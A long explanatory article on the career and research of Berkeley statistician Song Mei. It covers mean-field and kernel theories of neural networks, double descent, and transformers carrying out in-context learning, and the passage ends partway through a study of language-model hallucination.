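# Song Mei: career and research, from neural network theory to transformers and machine unlearning

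## Education, appointments, honours and teaching

Song Mei is a statistician and machine learning theorist at the University of California, Berkeley. He received his PhD from Stanford University in 2020 and then joined Berkeley as an assistant professor of Statistics and of Electrical Engineering and Computer Sciences. He mostly studies the mathematics of neural networks, the programs used in current image recognition and language models. Engineers learned by trial and error how to train these programs, and Mei looks for theorems that explain why the training works and where it can be expected to fail. He and his colleagues have also designed a method for making a language model forget chosen parts of its training data.

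### Two puzzles about neural networks

A neural network is a function with a great many adjustable numbers, its parameters. It takes an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and returns an output, such as a guess at what the photograph shows. Theorists often start from the two-layer neural network, which adds up many simple units (neurons), each applied to the same input. Mei wrote it down as follows in *Mean Field Theory and Tangent Kernel Theory of Neural Networks* (2019), a guest lecture from towards the end of his doctoral work:

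f(x) = (1/N) × [a₁σ(w₁·x) + a₂σ(w₂·x) + … + a_Nσ(w_N·x)]

Here x is the input, a list of numbers, and N is the number of neurons. Neuron i multiplies each number in x by a weight from its own list wᵢ, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function σ. A common σ returns zero for negative sums and leaves positive ones unchanged. The coefficient aᵢ sets the size and sign of that neuron's contribution to the total. Training the network means finding good values for all the a's and w's.

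That takes examples with known answers and a measure of how wrong the network is on them, such as the squared difference between its output and the right answer. The training error is the average of this measure over the examples used for training. The test error is the average over examples not used for training, and it is the one that matters when the network is put to use. In the lecture, Mei went through experiments on handwritten digits in which researchers trained networks on 50,000 examples and kept another 10,000 for the test.

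Gradient descent is the usual way of bringing the training error down. It works out, for every parameter, whether a small increase would raise or lower the error, moves all the parameters a short distance in the direction that lowers it, and repeats. In symbols, with θ for the whole set of parameters, R for the error and η for the size of the step:

θ(new) = θ(old) − η∇R(θ(old))

The gradient ∇R is the list of slopes. In practice, engineers mostly use a stochastic version, which estimates the slopes from a few randomly drawn examples at each step and so takes far less computation.

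Gradient descent reliably reaches the lowest point of an error surface only if the surface has the right shape, the simplest being a bowl. A neural network's error surface is not a bowl. If you swap two neurons in a well-trained network, along with their weights, the output stays the same, and so does the error. If you instead give both neurons the average of their old values, the network has one fewer distinct neuron and will usually fit worse. This worse setting is halfway between two equally good ones, which cannot happen in a bowl. Such a surface is called non-convex, and it may have hollows well above the lowest point where gradient descent gets stuck. In practice, though, gradient descent often gets the training error close to its minimum.

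Other theorists had tried to settle this by studying the surface directly, hoping to prove that it has no bad hollows. Mei's lecture listed several such results from 2016 and 2017. They covered networks with no bent function, networks with a σ that squares its input, or only the part of the surface close to a good solution. The theorems hold, but the networks in them are either unlike those people use or already nearly trained.

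The other puzzle concerns test error. A two-layer network with 1,000 neurons and inputs of 100 numbers has 101,000 parameters, about two for each of the 50,000 digits in the example above. Statisticians have traditionally warned against using so many, because a curve with enough bends can pass through every point of a scatter plot, measurement errors included, and then predict badly between the points. Large networks have enough parameters to memorise their training examples in this way, yet they often do well on new ones. Having so many parameters is called overparameterization, and doing well on new data is called generalization.

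### Stanford, Berkeley and teaching

Mei's doctoral thesis, *Computational and statistical theories for large-scale neural networks* (2020), opens with both puzzles. He submitted it to Stanford's Institute for Computational and Mathematical Engineering rather than the statistics department, though much of the thesis is statistics. Andrea Montanari, whose research spans statistics, information theory and the physics of disordered materials, supervised it. The statistician Iain Johnstone and the applied mathematician Lexing Ying served on the committee. The thesis covers only two-layer networks and compares two theories of how very wide ones train.

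Mei gave the guest lecture in the Stanford course STATS385 on 22 October 2019, a few months before he finished. He presented the two theories in turn, then the transition between them. He asked the class whether the simpler theory fully explains the success of neural networks, and went on to argue that it does not. When he turned to test error, he stated on a slide that he aimed to "find a tractable model that exhibits all the features" of a curve that experimenters had observed.

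That aim describes much of his work. He simplifies a system until he can calculate its behaviour exactly, then checks that it still does the same surprising thing as the real one. This makes every part of the explanation explicit. But each theorem holds for the simplified system, and a proof alone cannot show how far it carries over to a working model.

Mei also works outside neural network theory. In quantum computing, he has analysed the quantum approximate optimization algorithm, which alternates two adjustable quantum operations to search for a good solution. He studied its performance on random problems from physics (2022) and on recovering a signal buried in noise (2024). He has also studied how many examples a deep network needs to learn the noise removal used in diffusion models, which generate images and other data by removing noise step by step (2023). His work on uncertainty estimates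 examines why classifiers assign higher confidence to their predictions than their accuracy warrants, and why prediction ranges contain the true value less often than they should (both 2021).

Counts of his papers can include work by other people with the same name. The bibliographic index CSAuthors, in *Song Mei*, lists at least 66 papers under the name between 2003 and 2025, but one on hospital information systems, one on patriotic education for college students and several on breeding microbes for enzyme production are plainly by other people. Stanford's library catalogue adds "Researcher in data science" to his name to distinguish him from others.

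### Honours

Mei's earliest award at Berkeley is an Amazon Research Award from the 2023 cycle. Amazon Science's *Song Mei* lists the project under generative AI, with the title "Mathematical Foundations and Physical Principles of Foundation Models and Generative AI". A foundation model is a large model that its makers train once on broad data and that others then adapt to many uses. The title suggests that his interests had moved since his thesis, from two-layer networks to the large systems that companies were by then selling. His doctoral work already drew on physics, as one of its two theories treats the neurons of a network much as a physicist treats the particles of a gas.

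Mei received two larger honours in 2025, one of them a Sloan Research Fellowship. The Sloan Foundation's *2025 Sloan Research Fellows* (2025) lists him among 126 early-career scientists in the United States and Canada, 21 of them in mathematics. Each fellow receives $75,000 to spend on research over two years. Schelenz (2025), announcing the awards for the University of California's newsroom on 18 February, wrote that fellow scientists nominate the candidates and independent panels of senior scholars choose among them by their research accomplishments, creativity and potential. Of the six fellows at Berkeley, Mei and Tony Feng were the two in mathematics. Mei, a statistician, holds a mathematics fellowship because the foundation makes its awards in seven fields and statistics is not one of them.

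In 2025 Mei shared the Noether Early Career Scholar Award with Yuting Wei of the University of Pennsylvania. It is more a recognition of past work than a Sloan fellowship, which is given partly for promise. According to the American Statistical Association's *Gottfried E. Noether Awards*, the Noether award goes to a young researcher for significant accomplishments in nonparametric statistics, meaning methods that do not assume the data follow a formula with a few unknown constants. The association interprets the term broadly. Neural networks have many parameters, but they count as nonparametric in this broad sense because nobody assumes that the truth has the network's form. Candidates must be under 35 and within eight years of their PhD. The winner receives $2,500 and gives a lecture at the Joint Statistical Meetings, the field's large annual conference in North America.

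Under the association's rules, letters of support should describe what a nominee contributed independently to publications with several authors. This matters for Mei because he does most of his work in teams, and readers can seldom tell from the papers alone who contributed which idea. The letters are private, but the committee that chose him had asked for this information, so the prize is somewhat better evidence of his own contribution than a list of joint papers would be.

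His prize lecture was on quantum algorithms rather than neural networks. The American Statistical Association's *Awards and Lectures* (2025), the booklet for that August's meeting in Nashville, gives its title as "Can Quantum Algorithms Bridge the Statistical-Computational Gap in Random Combinatorial Optimization?" Combinatorial optimization is the search for the best of a vast but finite number of combinations, and in the random version chance determines how good each one is. For some of these problems, mathematicians can calculate how good the best combination is, but no fast algorithm they know of finds one that good. The gap in the title is the difference between the best combination and the best one a computer can find in reasonable time. His thesis addressed a similar question, whether gradient descent, also a practical procedure, reaches a solution as good as the best one available.

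### OpenAI's gpt-oss models

In the same month, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (Agarwal, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025), with Mei as one of its 124 authors. The paper presented two language models trained to reason through problems before answering. OpenAI released the models' weights, or trained parameters, under a licence that lets anyone use and modify them.

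The list gives no affiliations, and many researchers share Mei's name. But it also includes Yu Bai, who was Mei's main partner in his research on transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models. Two namesakes are unlikely to appear together, so this is almost certainly the Berkeley statistician. His role in the project is unclear, because the list puts the company's name first and then individuals in alphabetical order. It doesn't show who did what, or whether someone was an employee, a visiting researcher or a professor on leave.

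In June 2025 Mei was the last of eight authors, all at Berkeley, of *Generalization or Hallucination?* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025). The others included Stuart Russell and Michael I. Jordan, two of the university's best-known researchers in artificial intelligence. The paper examines why a language model that has learned a new fact sometimes draws correct conclusions from it and sometimes makes things up. It traces both behaviours to a single mechanism, in which the model associates two concepts and applies the association to new cases, whether or not the concepts are related.

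Suppose a model learns about several people who live in Paris and speak French, and then learns that Ana lives in Paris. It may sensibly infer that Ana speaks French. If the people in its examples lived in Paris and happened to play chess, the same mechanism may lead it to output that Ana plays chess. The team found the pattern in experiments on five language models, then reduced it to an artificial fact-recall task simple enough to analyze mathematically. This is the method from the Stanford lecture, applied six years later to much larger systems.

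Mei gave Berkeley as his only affiliation on that paper, and the American Statistical Association still listed him there in its August booklet. These listings show that he had not left the university for OpenAI as of summer 2025. They don't rule out a period of leave at the company, since a professor on leave normally keeps both the post and the university address.

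## Doctoral work with Andrea Montanari: how wide neural networks learn

The output of a two-layer network is an average over its N neurons, so it does not depend on their order. To predict the output, you only need to know how many neurons have which parameters. In a very wide network this count is close to a smooth density, just as a physicist can describe the air in a room by its density without listing the molecules. In *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layer Neural Networks* (2018), Mei, Montanari and Phan-Minh Nguyen worked out how training changes that density.

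### An equation for a crowd of neurons

Write θ for the parameters of one neuron, D numbers in all, and y for the right answer. Averaging the squared error over all possible examples and multiplying out the square gives

error = constant + (2/N) × Σᵢ V(θᵢ) + (1/N²) × Σᵢⱼ U(θᵢ, θⱼ)

V(θ) is minus the average of y times the neuron's output, so it is low for a neuron that tends to agree with the right answer. U(θ, θ′) is the average product of two neurons' outputs. It is high when the two respond alike, so a second copy of a useful neuron helps less than the first.

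Now let N grow and the training steps shrink. The density ρₜ of the neurons after training time t then follows a partial differential equation, which ties the change of a quantity over time to its variation from place to place:

∂ρₜ/∂t = 2ξ(t) ∇·(ρₜ ∇Ψ), where Ψ(θ; ρₜ) = V(θ) + ∫ U(θ, θ′) ρₜ(θ′) dθ′

The left side is the rate at which neurons accumulate at a given θ. Ψ is like the height of the ground at θ, and each neuron moves downhill. The slope ∇Ψ determines its direction and speed. The second part of Ψ depends on where the other neurons are, so the ground shifts as they move. Multiplying by ρₜ gives the flow of neurons, and ∇· gives the difference between the flow into a small region and the flow out of it. The factor ξ(t) accounts for changes in the step size during training. Theorists call this the mean-field limit because the other neurons affect each one only through their average.

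The equation does not contain N, the number of neurons, so once a network is wide enough, adding neurons hardly changes how it learns. This is one reason why huge networks need not do worse than large ones. The description also removes the obstacle that swapped neurons created, because swapping two neurons leaves the density unchanged, and the error is a convex (bowl-shaped) function of the density.

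Training still isn't guaranteed to reach the bottom of the bowl. Gradient descent moves each neuron gradually and can't make it vanish in one place and reappear in another, so some paths down are unavailable. Whether training finds the best solution depends on the task and the starting point. Mei and colleagues proved that it does, or nearly does, in a few cases.

In one of them, the network must distinguish points from two bell-shaped clouds with the same centre, one wider than the other. If the number of dimensions d is large enough and N is at least a fixed multiple of d, stochastic gradient descent from suitable starting weights gets as close as desired to the lowest possible error. The number of examples it needs grows in proportion to d and does not depend on N. The same conclusion holds in a harder version, where the clouds differ only along certain directions that the network has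 to find.

There is also a general theorem for training with a little random noise in every step and a penalty on large parameters. The noise makes the density converge to a single equilibrium from almost any starting point, and that equilibrium is near the optimum when the noise is weak. However, the time needed to converge may grow exponentially with D.

The team also constructed an example in which training can fail, using 800 neurons, 320 dimensions and a function σ that dips before it rises. Depending on the size of the starting weights, training ended at a low error or got stuck at a high one, and the equation predicted both outcomes. The team warned that their examples "are not realistic". The proof that the equation tracks training requires that training use each data point only once and that the network have many more neurons than D, and the guaranteed accuracy worsens exponentially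 with training time.

Three other teams derived the same limit at about the same time. One of them, Lénaïc Chizat and Francis Bach, proved convergence to the optimum without added noise for a broad class of networks whose neurons start out spread over all possible parameters. Their theorem doesn't give how many neurons this takes.

Theodor Misiakiewicz, then in Stanford's statistics department, joined Mei and Montanari for the next step. Requiring many more neurons than D is awkward, because D grows with the size of the input. Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2019), in *Mean-field theory of two-layers neural networks*, removed that dependence. In their bounds the necessary width depends on how regular the data are, however many dimensions the data have. They also allowed the coefficients a to grow during training, as they do in ordinary networks, which the 2018 proof had ruled out. (With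 both growing coefficients and added noise, the bound still depends on the dimension.)

### The kernel regime and what it cannot learn

There is another way to make a network infinitely wide, and it gives a different theory. Divide the sum of the neurons by √N instead of N. Each neuron now contributes more, so a tiny movement of every neuron is enough to fit the training data, and the parameters end up very close to their random starting values θ⁰. Over such short distances the network is nearly a straight-line function of its parameters:

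f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ⁰) + (θ − θ⁰)·∇f(x; θ⁰)

Training then only fits the weights on a fixed list of features, the entries of ∇f(x; θ⁰). This is ordinary linear regression, whose error surface is bowl-shaped, so gradient descent provably brings the training error to zero, even in networks with many layers. Statisticians call this a kernel method. It predicts the answer for a new input by combining the training answers according to a fixed measure of similarity between inputs.

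This kernel regime explains why training succeeds, but Behrooz Ghorbani, Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari argued against it as a full explanation of neural networks in *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension* (2019). They took inputs spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions and split the function to be learned into a constant, a linear part, a quadratic part and so on. If the number of samples lies between dᵏ and dᵏ⁺¹, a kernel method learns at most the part up to degree k, and everything of higher degree remains in the error.

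With d = 100 and 50,000 samples, the sample size lies between d² = 10,000 and d³ = 1,000,000, so the method learns at most a quadratic. On a purely cubic target such as x₁³ − 3x₁, it does no better than guessing a constant until the sample size approaches a million. The theorem applies as d grows without limit, with the sample size well away from exact powers of d. The degree-2 limit at d = 100 is therefore a prediction, not a guarantee, although Ghorbani and colleagues report that their analysis matches actual behaviour from about that dimension.

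Adding layers doesn't help, because the theorem covers every kernel that treats all directions alike, and standard deep networks in the kernel regime have such kernels. Training that moves the parameters substantially can help a great deal. If the target is itself a single neuron, σ(w·x) with w unknown, gradient descent on one neuron learns it efficiently, while a kernel method has to fit its polynomial parts degree by degree and always misses the higher-degree ones.

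The handwritten digits in Mei's Stanford lecture have the same dimension and sample size as this example, but they are not spread evenly over a sphere, so the theorem does not limit a kernel method to quadratics on them. In practice, kernel methods sometimes perform nearly as well as neural networks and sometimes much worse. The same four researchers offered an explanation in *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?* (2020). In their model, the target depends on only a few directions of the input. If the inputs also vary mostly along those directions, a kernel method behaves as if the problem had few dimensions and does well. If the inputs vary about as much in irrelevant directions, it does badly, but a trained network can still pick out the relevant ones. When the researchers tested this by adding noise to the inputs, the kernel methods' accuracy fell fast, while the networks'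 accuracy also fell but stayed much higher.

Results on real photographs are harder to interpret. Mei showed his class results by Sanjeev Arora and colleagues on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures. The best networks misclassified under 5% of the pictures, and the best kernel version of a network misclassified 23%. An ordinarily trained network of the same design as that kernel misclassified 19%, so only four points of the gap came from the kernel approximation and the rest came from design and training methods. In his thesis, Mei concluded that networks in the kernel regime are no better than polynomial regression in high dimensions, but said only that networks in the mean-field regime "can potentially perform better".

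### Double descent in a model that can be solved

The kernel regime still has uses, including explaining double descent, a pattern experimenters saw in test error as models grew. The error fell, climbed to a peak around the point where the model could just fit all its training data, and then fell again, often to its lowest value. The traditional warning against too many parameters implied that the error would keep rising after the first fall. Mei wanted to reproduce the double descent curve in a solvable model, and he and Montanari found one in 2019.

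Mei and Montanari (2019), in *The generalization error of random features regression*, took a two-layer network, drew its first-layer weights at random and froze them. Only the N coefficients a remain to train, with a penalty λ that discourages large ones. This random features model is about the simplest member of the kernel regime. They let the number of features N, the number of samples n and the dimension d all grow in fixed proportion. For a linear target of strength F² and noise of variance τ² in the answers, they proved that

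test error → F² × B + τ² × C

B and C are explicit functions of N/d, n/d, λ and a few averages of σ. The expressions are long, and evaluating them requires first solving a pair of coupled equations, but the formula gives the error itself, while most theory gives only an upper bound. Simulations at several dimensions closely matched the formula.

The peak lies where N = n. With 100 dimensions and 300 samples, for example, it comes at about 300 features. There the model has just enough features to match every training answer, but only by using very large coefficients, whose effects cancel on the training examples and cause large errors elsewhere. With more features, many sets of coefficients fit the data. Gradient descent starting from zero finds the set with the smallest coefficients, and these can be smaller when there are more features.

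Earlier calculations for plain linear regression had reproduced the peak, but their error was lowest with fewer parameters than samples, unless the theorist added a special assumption about what the model leaves out. In the random features model, the error is lowest when N is far larger than n, as in the experiments. The peak also appears when the answers contain no noise, which matters because the answers are nearly noise-free in many tasks neural networks are used for.

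Two further results are relevant to the old advice against having too many parameters. When λ is tuned for each N, the peak disappears and the error falls as the model grows, so the peak comes largely from too weak a penalty. When the signal is strong enough compared with the noise, the best penalty is practically zero, and a model that fits its training data almost perfectly, noise included, predicts as well as any in the family. Mei and Montanari traced this to the curved part of σ, which acts like a built-in penalty in a wide network.

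This solves the second puzzle of Mei's thesis, but only for the random features model, which learns just the linear part of its target when the sample size is proportional to d. The formula shows that excess parameters can be harmless, though it does not explain how trained networks learn as much as they do.

### Do simplified networks explain real ones?

A sceptic could accept these theorems and still object that nobody uses such networks, since real ones have many layers, learn from photographs or text, and have parameters that change during training. *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the mathematics of the kernel regime is beautiful but that networks do not learn that way. Mei would probably agree. In 2019 he listed the nearly fixed weights as unrealistic, and his theorems with Ghorbani are some of the best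 evidence that the kernel regime leaves something out.

The mean-field limit holds up better because its neurons do move and so learn new features of the data. Partly for this reason, the LessWrong author softened an earlier verdict on the field. The essay also cites a practical result, Greg Yang's μP method, which lets engineers tune settings such as the step size on a small network and reuse them on a wide one. Yang's general theory includes both the kernel and the mean-field limits as special cases. Mei contributed to this only indirectly, since the essay traces Yang's tools mainly to a separate line of work at Google on how signals pass through untrained networks. The LessWrong author still thinks nobody has explained why large networks do well on new data.

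In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) defend simplification in general. They argue that physicists learned a great deal from the hydrogen atom and the frictionless spring, and that theorists can learn as much from solvable networks and infinite-width limits if they check the predictions by experiment. They concede that theory plays little part in the daily work of building networks.

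The defence is strongest where someone has made the check, and few such checks exist for deeper networks. Nguyen (2019), in *Mean Field Limit of the Learning Dynamics of Multilayer Neural Networks*, extended the equations to these networks. He trained four-layer networks with 100 to 1,600 neurons per layer on handwritten digits, and the learning curves of the wider ones nearly coincided, as the theory predicts. He described his derivation as non-rigorous.

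### What later work has done with the results

Researchers long treated the two theories as rivals, and much recent work studies cases that fall between them. *Asymptotic Analysis of Two-Layer Neural Networks after One Gradient Step* (2025), which cites Mei's papers on both, studies a network whose first layer has had one step of training, whereas in a random features model that layer stays fixed.

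In *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, Montanari and Urbani (2025) followed training to the end and found the behavior described by both theories in a single run. Their network has m neurons and learns a noisy target that depends on one hidden direction of the input. Unlike the 2018 analysis, theirs allows training to reuse examples. Early on, the network learns the hidden direction, and training and test error fall together. Then, for a long time, training error falls slowly while test error hardly changes. After a time proportional to m, the network starts to fit the noise. Its test error rises, it loses the hidden direction, and it ends with the error of a kernel method. Montanari and Urbani call this last phase "feature unlearning".

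In his lecture *Dynamical phenomena in nonlinear learning* that August, Montanari (2025) cited the 2018 equation as correct for the early phase. He advised starting with small second-layer coefficients, as the mean-field theory does, and stopping training early. Wider networks leave more time to stop because they begin to overfit later, the opposite of what one would naively expect.

The order is reversed in the 2019 paper with Misiakiewicz, where kernel behaviour came before mean-field behaviour, because the settings differ. Mei and colleagues chose a starting scale that produces a brief kernel phase, and they assumed a fresh example at every step, so the network had no fixed set of noisy answers to memorise. The late kernel phase in the 2025 work comes from memorising such a set.

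Much of the 2025 account rests on an approximation from statistical physics, which agrees well with experiments on networks. Montanari and Urbani proved parts of the account, including a lower limit on how soon overfitting can begin. They also proved that the mean-field equations track the early phase, but only for a training time that grows extremely slowly with the width m, as the cube root of its logarithm.

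## Work with Yu Bai: how transformers learn from examples in the prompt

The networks in Mei's doctoral work learn by changing their parameters. A language model can also learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt, the text a user gives it, without changing its parameters. Mei's main collaborator in studying how this is possible was Yu Bai, a machine learning theorist who finished his own Stanford PhD in 2019 and then joined Salesforce's research lab in Palo Alto. Both were later named on OpenAI's gpt-oss author list.

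Mei and Bai had published together since 2018, when they wrote a paper with Montanari on non-convex error surfaces. The CSAuthors page *Yu Bai* also lists many papers on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. Mei co-wrote several of these, including studies of how much a program must play to learn good strategies in games with hidden information or many players.

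### Attention and in-context learning

A transformer cuts its input into tokens, which in text are words or pieces of words, and represents each one by a list of numbers. Its attention layers let each position draw on the others. From its list, every position computes three further lists: a query, a key and a value. The match between the query at position i and the key at position j determines how much of j's value the layer adds to position i:

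new hᵢ = hᵢ + average over j of score(qᵢ·kⱼ) × vⱼ

An attention layer usually runs several such computations, called heads, in parallel and adds their results. A small two-layer network then processes each position separately.

A transformer learns the matrices that produce its queries, keys and values during training, and they stay the same when people use the model. Yet if a prompt gives three English words with their French translations and then a fourth English word, a good language model supplies the fourth translation. Researchers call this in-context learning. In 2022 Shivam Garg and colleagues made it easier to study by training transformers on numbers instead of text. Each prompt listed inputs x with their answers y, then a new x. A hidden rule related x to y, and it changed from prompt to prompt. The transformers predicted the missing y about as well as standard statistical methods.

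### A step of gradient descent in each layer

In *Transformers as Statisticians*, Bai, Chen and colleagues (2023) showed how a fixed network could do this. They gave explicit parameters that make each attention layer carry out one step of gradient descent on the examples in the prompt. Each step updates the coefficients w of a small statistical model, not the transformer's own parameters. The transformer stores w in spare entries of its lists.

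Suppose the prompt contains the points (1, 2) and (2, 4), and the model to fit is y = wx. Half the sum of the squared errors is ½(w − 2)² + ½(2w − 4)², and its slope at w is 5w − 10. If gradient descent starts from w = 0 with step size 0.1, the first step gives 0 − 0.1 × (−10) = 1. The next two give 1.5 and 1.75, so each step halves the distance to the correct value, 2. For a new input x = 3, the prediction after three steps is 5.25, and further steps bring it closer to 6.

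An attention layer can do this arithmetic because the slope is a sum over examples of (w·xⱼ − yⱼ) × xⱼ. The query holds w and the key holds xⱼ and yⱼ, so their match can be the error w·xⱼ − yⱼ. The value is xⱼ multiplied by minus the step size. Adding up the contributions gives exactly the change in w. The team's version of attention turns negative scores into zero, so the layer needs one head for positive errors and another for negative ones. A marker at each position keeps the unanswered question out of the sum. After L layers w has moved L steps, and one more layer multiplies it by the new x. (Bai and colleagues average the errors instead of summing them, so their version would need step size 0.2 to take the same steps.)

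This calculation is least squares, the standard way to fit a line. With N examples, d coefficients and noise of variance σ², the constructed transformer's expected error exceeds that of the best linear rule by at most roughly dσ²/N, and no method can improve on that rate.

Small changes to the design let the transformer carry out other methods. Ridge regression adds a penalty on the squares of the coefficients, which steadies the fit when the data are noisy. For this, the transformer needs at most three heads per layer, and each tenfold increase in accuracy takes only a fixed number of extra layers, provided the examples determine the coefficients reasonably well. Lasso penalises the coefficients' absolute sizes instead, which sets many of them to exactly zero. The small network after each attention layer sets them to zero, and the number of layers grows in proportion to the accuracy required.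 Generalized linear models pass w·x through a fixed curve, as logistic regression does to turn it into a probability.

The team built a transformer that trains a two-layer neural network inside itself, using two of the transformer's layers for each training step. The guarantee is much weaker in this case because the error surface is non-convex, so the small inaccuracies of each layer can grow exponentially with the number of steps, rather than just adding up as they do on a bowl-shaped surface.

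Other groups had already shown that transformers can imitate gradient descent for linear regression. Bai and colleagues extended this result to many more methods and bounded the error over many steps.

### Choosing a method to fit the data

A statistician with new data also has to decide which method to use. The paper's most original result is that a single transformer can make this choice using only the examples in the prompt. The team proved this for two procedures.

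In the procedure they call post-ICL validation (ICL stands for in-context learning), the transformer sets some examples aside and fits K candidate models to the rest. Three further layers measure each candidate's error on the held-out examples and output a blend of the candidates whose error is within a small tolerance γ of the lowest. The guarantee is

true error of the blend ≤ lowest true error of any candidate + largest gap between a candidate's held-out error and its true error + γ

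The gap shrinks as the number of held-out examples grows.

This is useful when the noise level of the answers in the prompt is unknown. The best ridge penalty is dσ²/N for d coefficients, N examples and noise level σ. With 20 coefficients and 40 examples, it is 0.005 when σ = 0.1 and 0.125 when σ = 0.5, so a penalty suited to one noise level is off by a factor of 25 at the other. When the noise takes one of K levels, a transformer that selects its penalty by validation comes within about (log K/N)^(1/3) of the lowest average error that any method could achieve. This bound shrinks slowly, since halving it takes eight times as many examples.

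In pre-ICL testing, the transformer tests the data before fitting a model to it. A single attention layer with six heads can check whether all the answers y are 0 or 1. If so, the constructed transformer closely approximates logistic regression, which suits yes-or-no answers. If the answers come from a continuous distribution that is not concentrated near 0 and 1, it approximates least squares with high probability.

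The team then trained transformers to test whether they behaved this way. Each input was a list of 20 numbers, and in most experiments training ran for 300,000 steps on fresh prompts. They tested each transformer on 6,400 new prompts. Transformers with the architecture from the theory (12 layers of eight heads), trained on one task at a time, matched the best standard method on four of five tasks. The exception was sparse regression, where only three of the 20 coefficients are nonzero and the prompt has ten examples. On that task, the transformer beat least squares but matched Lasso only for some choices of penalty.

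They also used the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, in their experiments on choosing between methods. One transformer trained on both noise levels came close to the best possible error at each and beat ridge regression with any single fixed penalty. Transformers trained on one noise level did worse on the other. Another transformer, trained on a mixture of regression and classification, matched least squares on regression tasks and logistic regression on classification tasks when the prompt had 40 examples.

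These results show that a trained transformer adapts to its data, but not how it does so. In the noise experiment, the ideal predictor is a blend of ridge regressions, with weights that depend on the data. A network could approximate that blend directly, without holding out any examples.

### Does training find these solutions?

The constructions prove that suitable parameters exist, but not that training finds them or that the language models people use work this way. Bai and colleagues also proved that if training reaches the lowest possible error on n prompts, the transformer will do nearly as well on new prompts, with a shortfall that shrinks like 1/√n. They assumed that training reaches this minimum, and whether it does is the first puzzle of Mei's thesis.

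In their sparse regression experiment, ordinary training did not produce a transformer better than least squares, although a deep enough transformer can carry out Lasso. To get the result above, the team added a term to the training error that rewarded the network for storing the true coefficients in its second-to-last layer, and trained for two million steps. In 2023, Ruiqi Zhang, Spencer Frei and Peter Bartlett showed that gradient descent does succeed in a simpler case, where it trains a single simplified attention layer to perform in-context linear regression.

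One way around the problem is to simplify the model until training is guaranteed to succeed. In *What Can a Single Attention Layer Learn?* (2023), Fu, Guo and colleagues, including Bai and Mei, fixed the query and key matrices at random values and trained only the value matrices. This is the random features model from Mei's doctoral work, with attention heads in place of neurons, and its error surface is again a bowl. The targets were averages, over all positions, of some function of one query token and one other token. With enough heads, the excess error falls as 1/√n, where n is the number of samples, and for the examples they worked out it does not depend on how many tokens the input has. An ordinary random features network does worse because it has to learn that the order of the tokens is irrelevant. But because the query and key matrices are fixed, the layer cannot learn where to attend,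 which is much of the purpose of attention.

In *Transformers as Decision Makers*, Lin, Bai and Mei (2023) studied what a full transformer learns from records of decisions. Their main example is the bandit problem, in which a program repeatedly chooses among actions with unknown average rewards and must balance trying new actions against repeating good ones. Each training record lists the choices made and the rewards received, along with an expert's choice for every round. They proved that, with enough records, the best-fitting transformer imitates what the expert would do on average given only the history in the prompt.

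When the expert already knows the best action and always picks it, a short history may not contain enough information to identify that action, so the transformer learns to choose each action with the probability that it is the best one. This is Thompson sampling, a well-known bandit strategy, although the expert never chooses this way. If the strategy that produced the histories differs from the one the transformer learns to imitate, the bound on the number of records needed can grow exponentially with the number of rounds.

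LinUCB is a strategy that predicts each action's reward by ridge regression and adds a bonus for uncertainty. In simulations of 200 rounds, an eight-layer transformer trained on 100,000 records of LinUCB did about as well as LinUCB. Another transformer, trained on the best actions in a five-action problem, matched Thompson sampling, as the theorem implies.

Lin and colleagues also reported that, in early experiments, their trained transformers did poorly when the rewards followed a different distribution or the run lasted longer than in training. LinUCB would need little adjustment for a longer run, so the transformers had probably learned something that resembles it on familiar problems, rather than the general procedure in the proof.

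### Heads that switch themselves off

In *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024), Guo, Pai and colleagues, again including Bai and Mei, studied what happens inside actual language models. They started from engineers' odd finding that many heads direct most of their attention to the first token of the input, even when it is only a marker for the start of the text.

They reproduced the oddity in a one-layer transformer trained on a toy task with 64 characters. Each character is usually drawn according to how often it follows the previous one in Shakespeare. After a "t", an "e" or a space, the next character instead repeats the one just before that "t", "e" or space. The trained head copies the earlier character in these three cases. In all other cases it attends to the start marker, whose value is close to zero, so it adds almost nothing. The team calls the head dormant when this happens.

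The cause is softmax, the standard formula for turning scores into attention weights. The weights must add up to one, so a head with nothing useful to contribute still has to attend to something. As the start marker gets more attention during training, its value shrinks, which makes it a better place to send unwanted attention. The team proved each half of this feedback loop for a simplified model. They predicted that replacing softmax with a function that allows all the weights to be zero would break the loop, and in the toy task it did. Independently, at about the same time, Gu and colleagues prevented the same pattern in language models of up to a billion parameters by replacing softmax with another function that doesn't require the weights to add up to one.

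In Llama 2, a language model from Meta, Guo and colleagues found a head that is active on computer code and dormant on Wikipedia articles. They also followed the training of another model, OLMo. As predicted, the value of the first token shrank and the scores from all other positions settled near a common number, but the evidence on how fast the scores grow was inconclusive. These findings are good evidence that a toy model can predict behaviour in a real one, though they concern idle heads and don't show that language models run gradient descent on their prompts.

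It also complicates the earlier theory. *Transformers as Statisticians* replaced softmax with a simpler function "for technical convenience", on the grounds that this did not affect the essence of the study. That is plausible when studying which methods a transformer can carry out, but the choice of function determines whether idle heads appear at all.

### Learning new facts and drawing false conclusions

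In 2025 Mei continued this line of work with colleagues at Berkeley. *How do LLMs perform two-hop reasoning in context?*, by Tianyu Guo, Mei and others, is about problems where a model must chain two facts from its prompt. *Generalization or Hallucination?* is about facts a model learns in further training, and it comes closest to showing what training finds.

Huang and colleagues invented 100 people and divided them into five groups of 20. Everyone in a group shared a first fact, such as the city they lived in, and a second, such as a language. The team trained the models on the first fact for everyone but on the second for only four people per group. They then tested the models on the second fact for the other 16, measuring where the correct answer ranked among ten candidates, with 0 as the top rank. If the second fact was a language, a model that ranked the languages above the other candidates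 but in random order would average 2.

When the cities were paired with their real languages, the five models averaged between 0.00 and 0.13. The team also tried four arbitrary pairings, such as country of birth with programming language. The average was below 2 in 17 of the 20 combinations of model and pairing, so the models usually extended the meaningless pattern to new people as well. The effect was uneven. Qwen-2-7B, for example, averaged 4.55 when the team swapped the languages among the cities. The figures are also favourable because the team tried six training speeds for each case and reported the one with the best test result.

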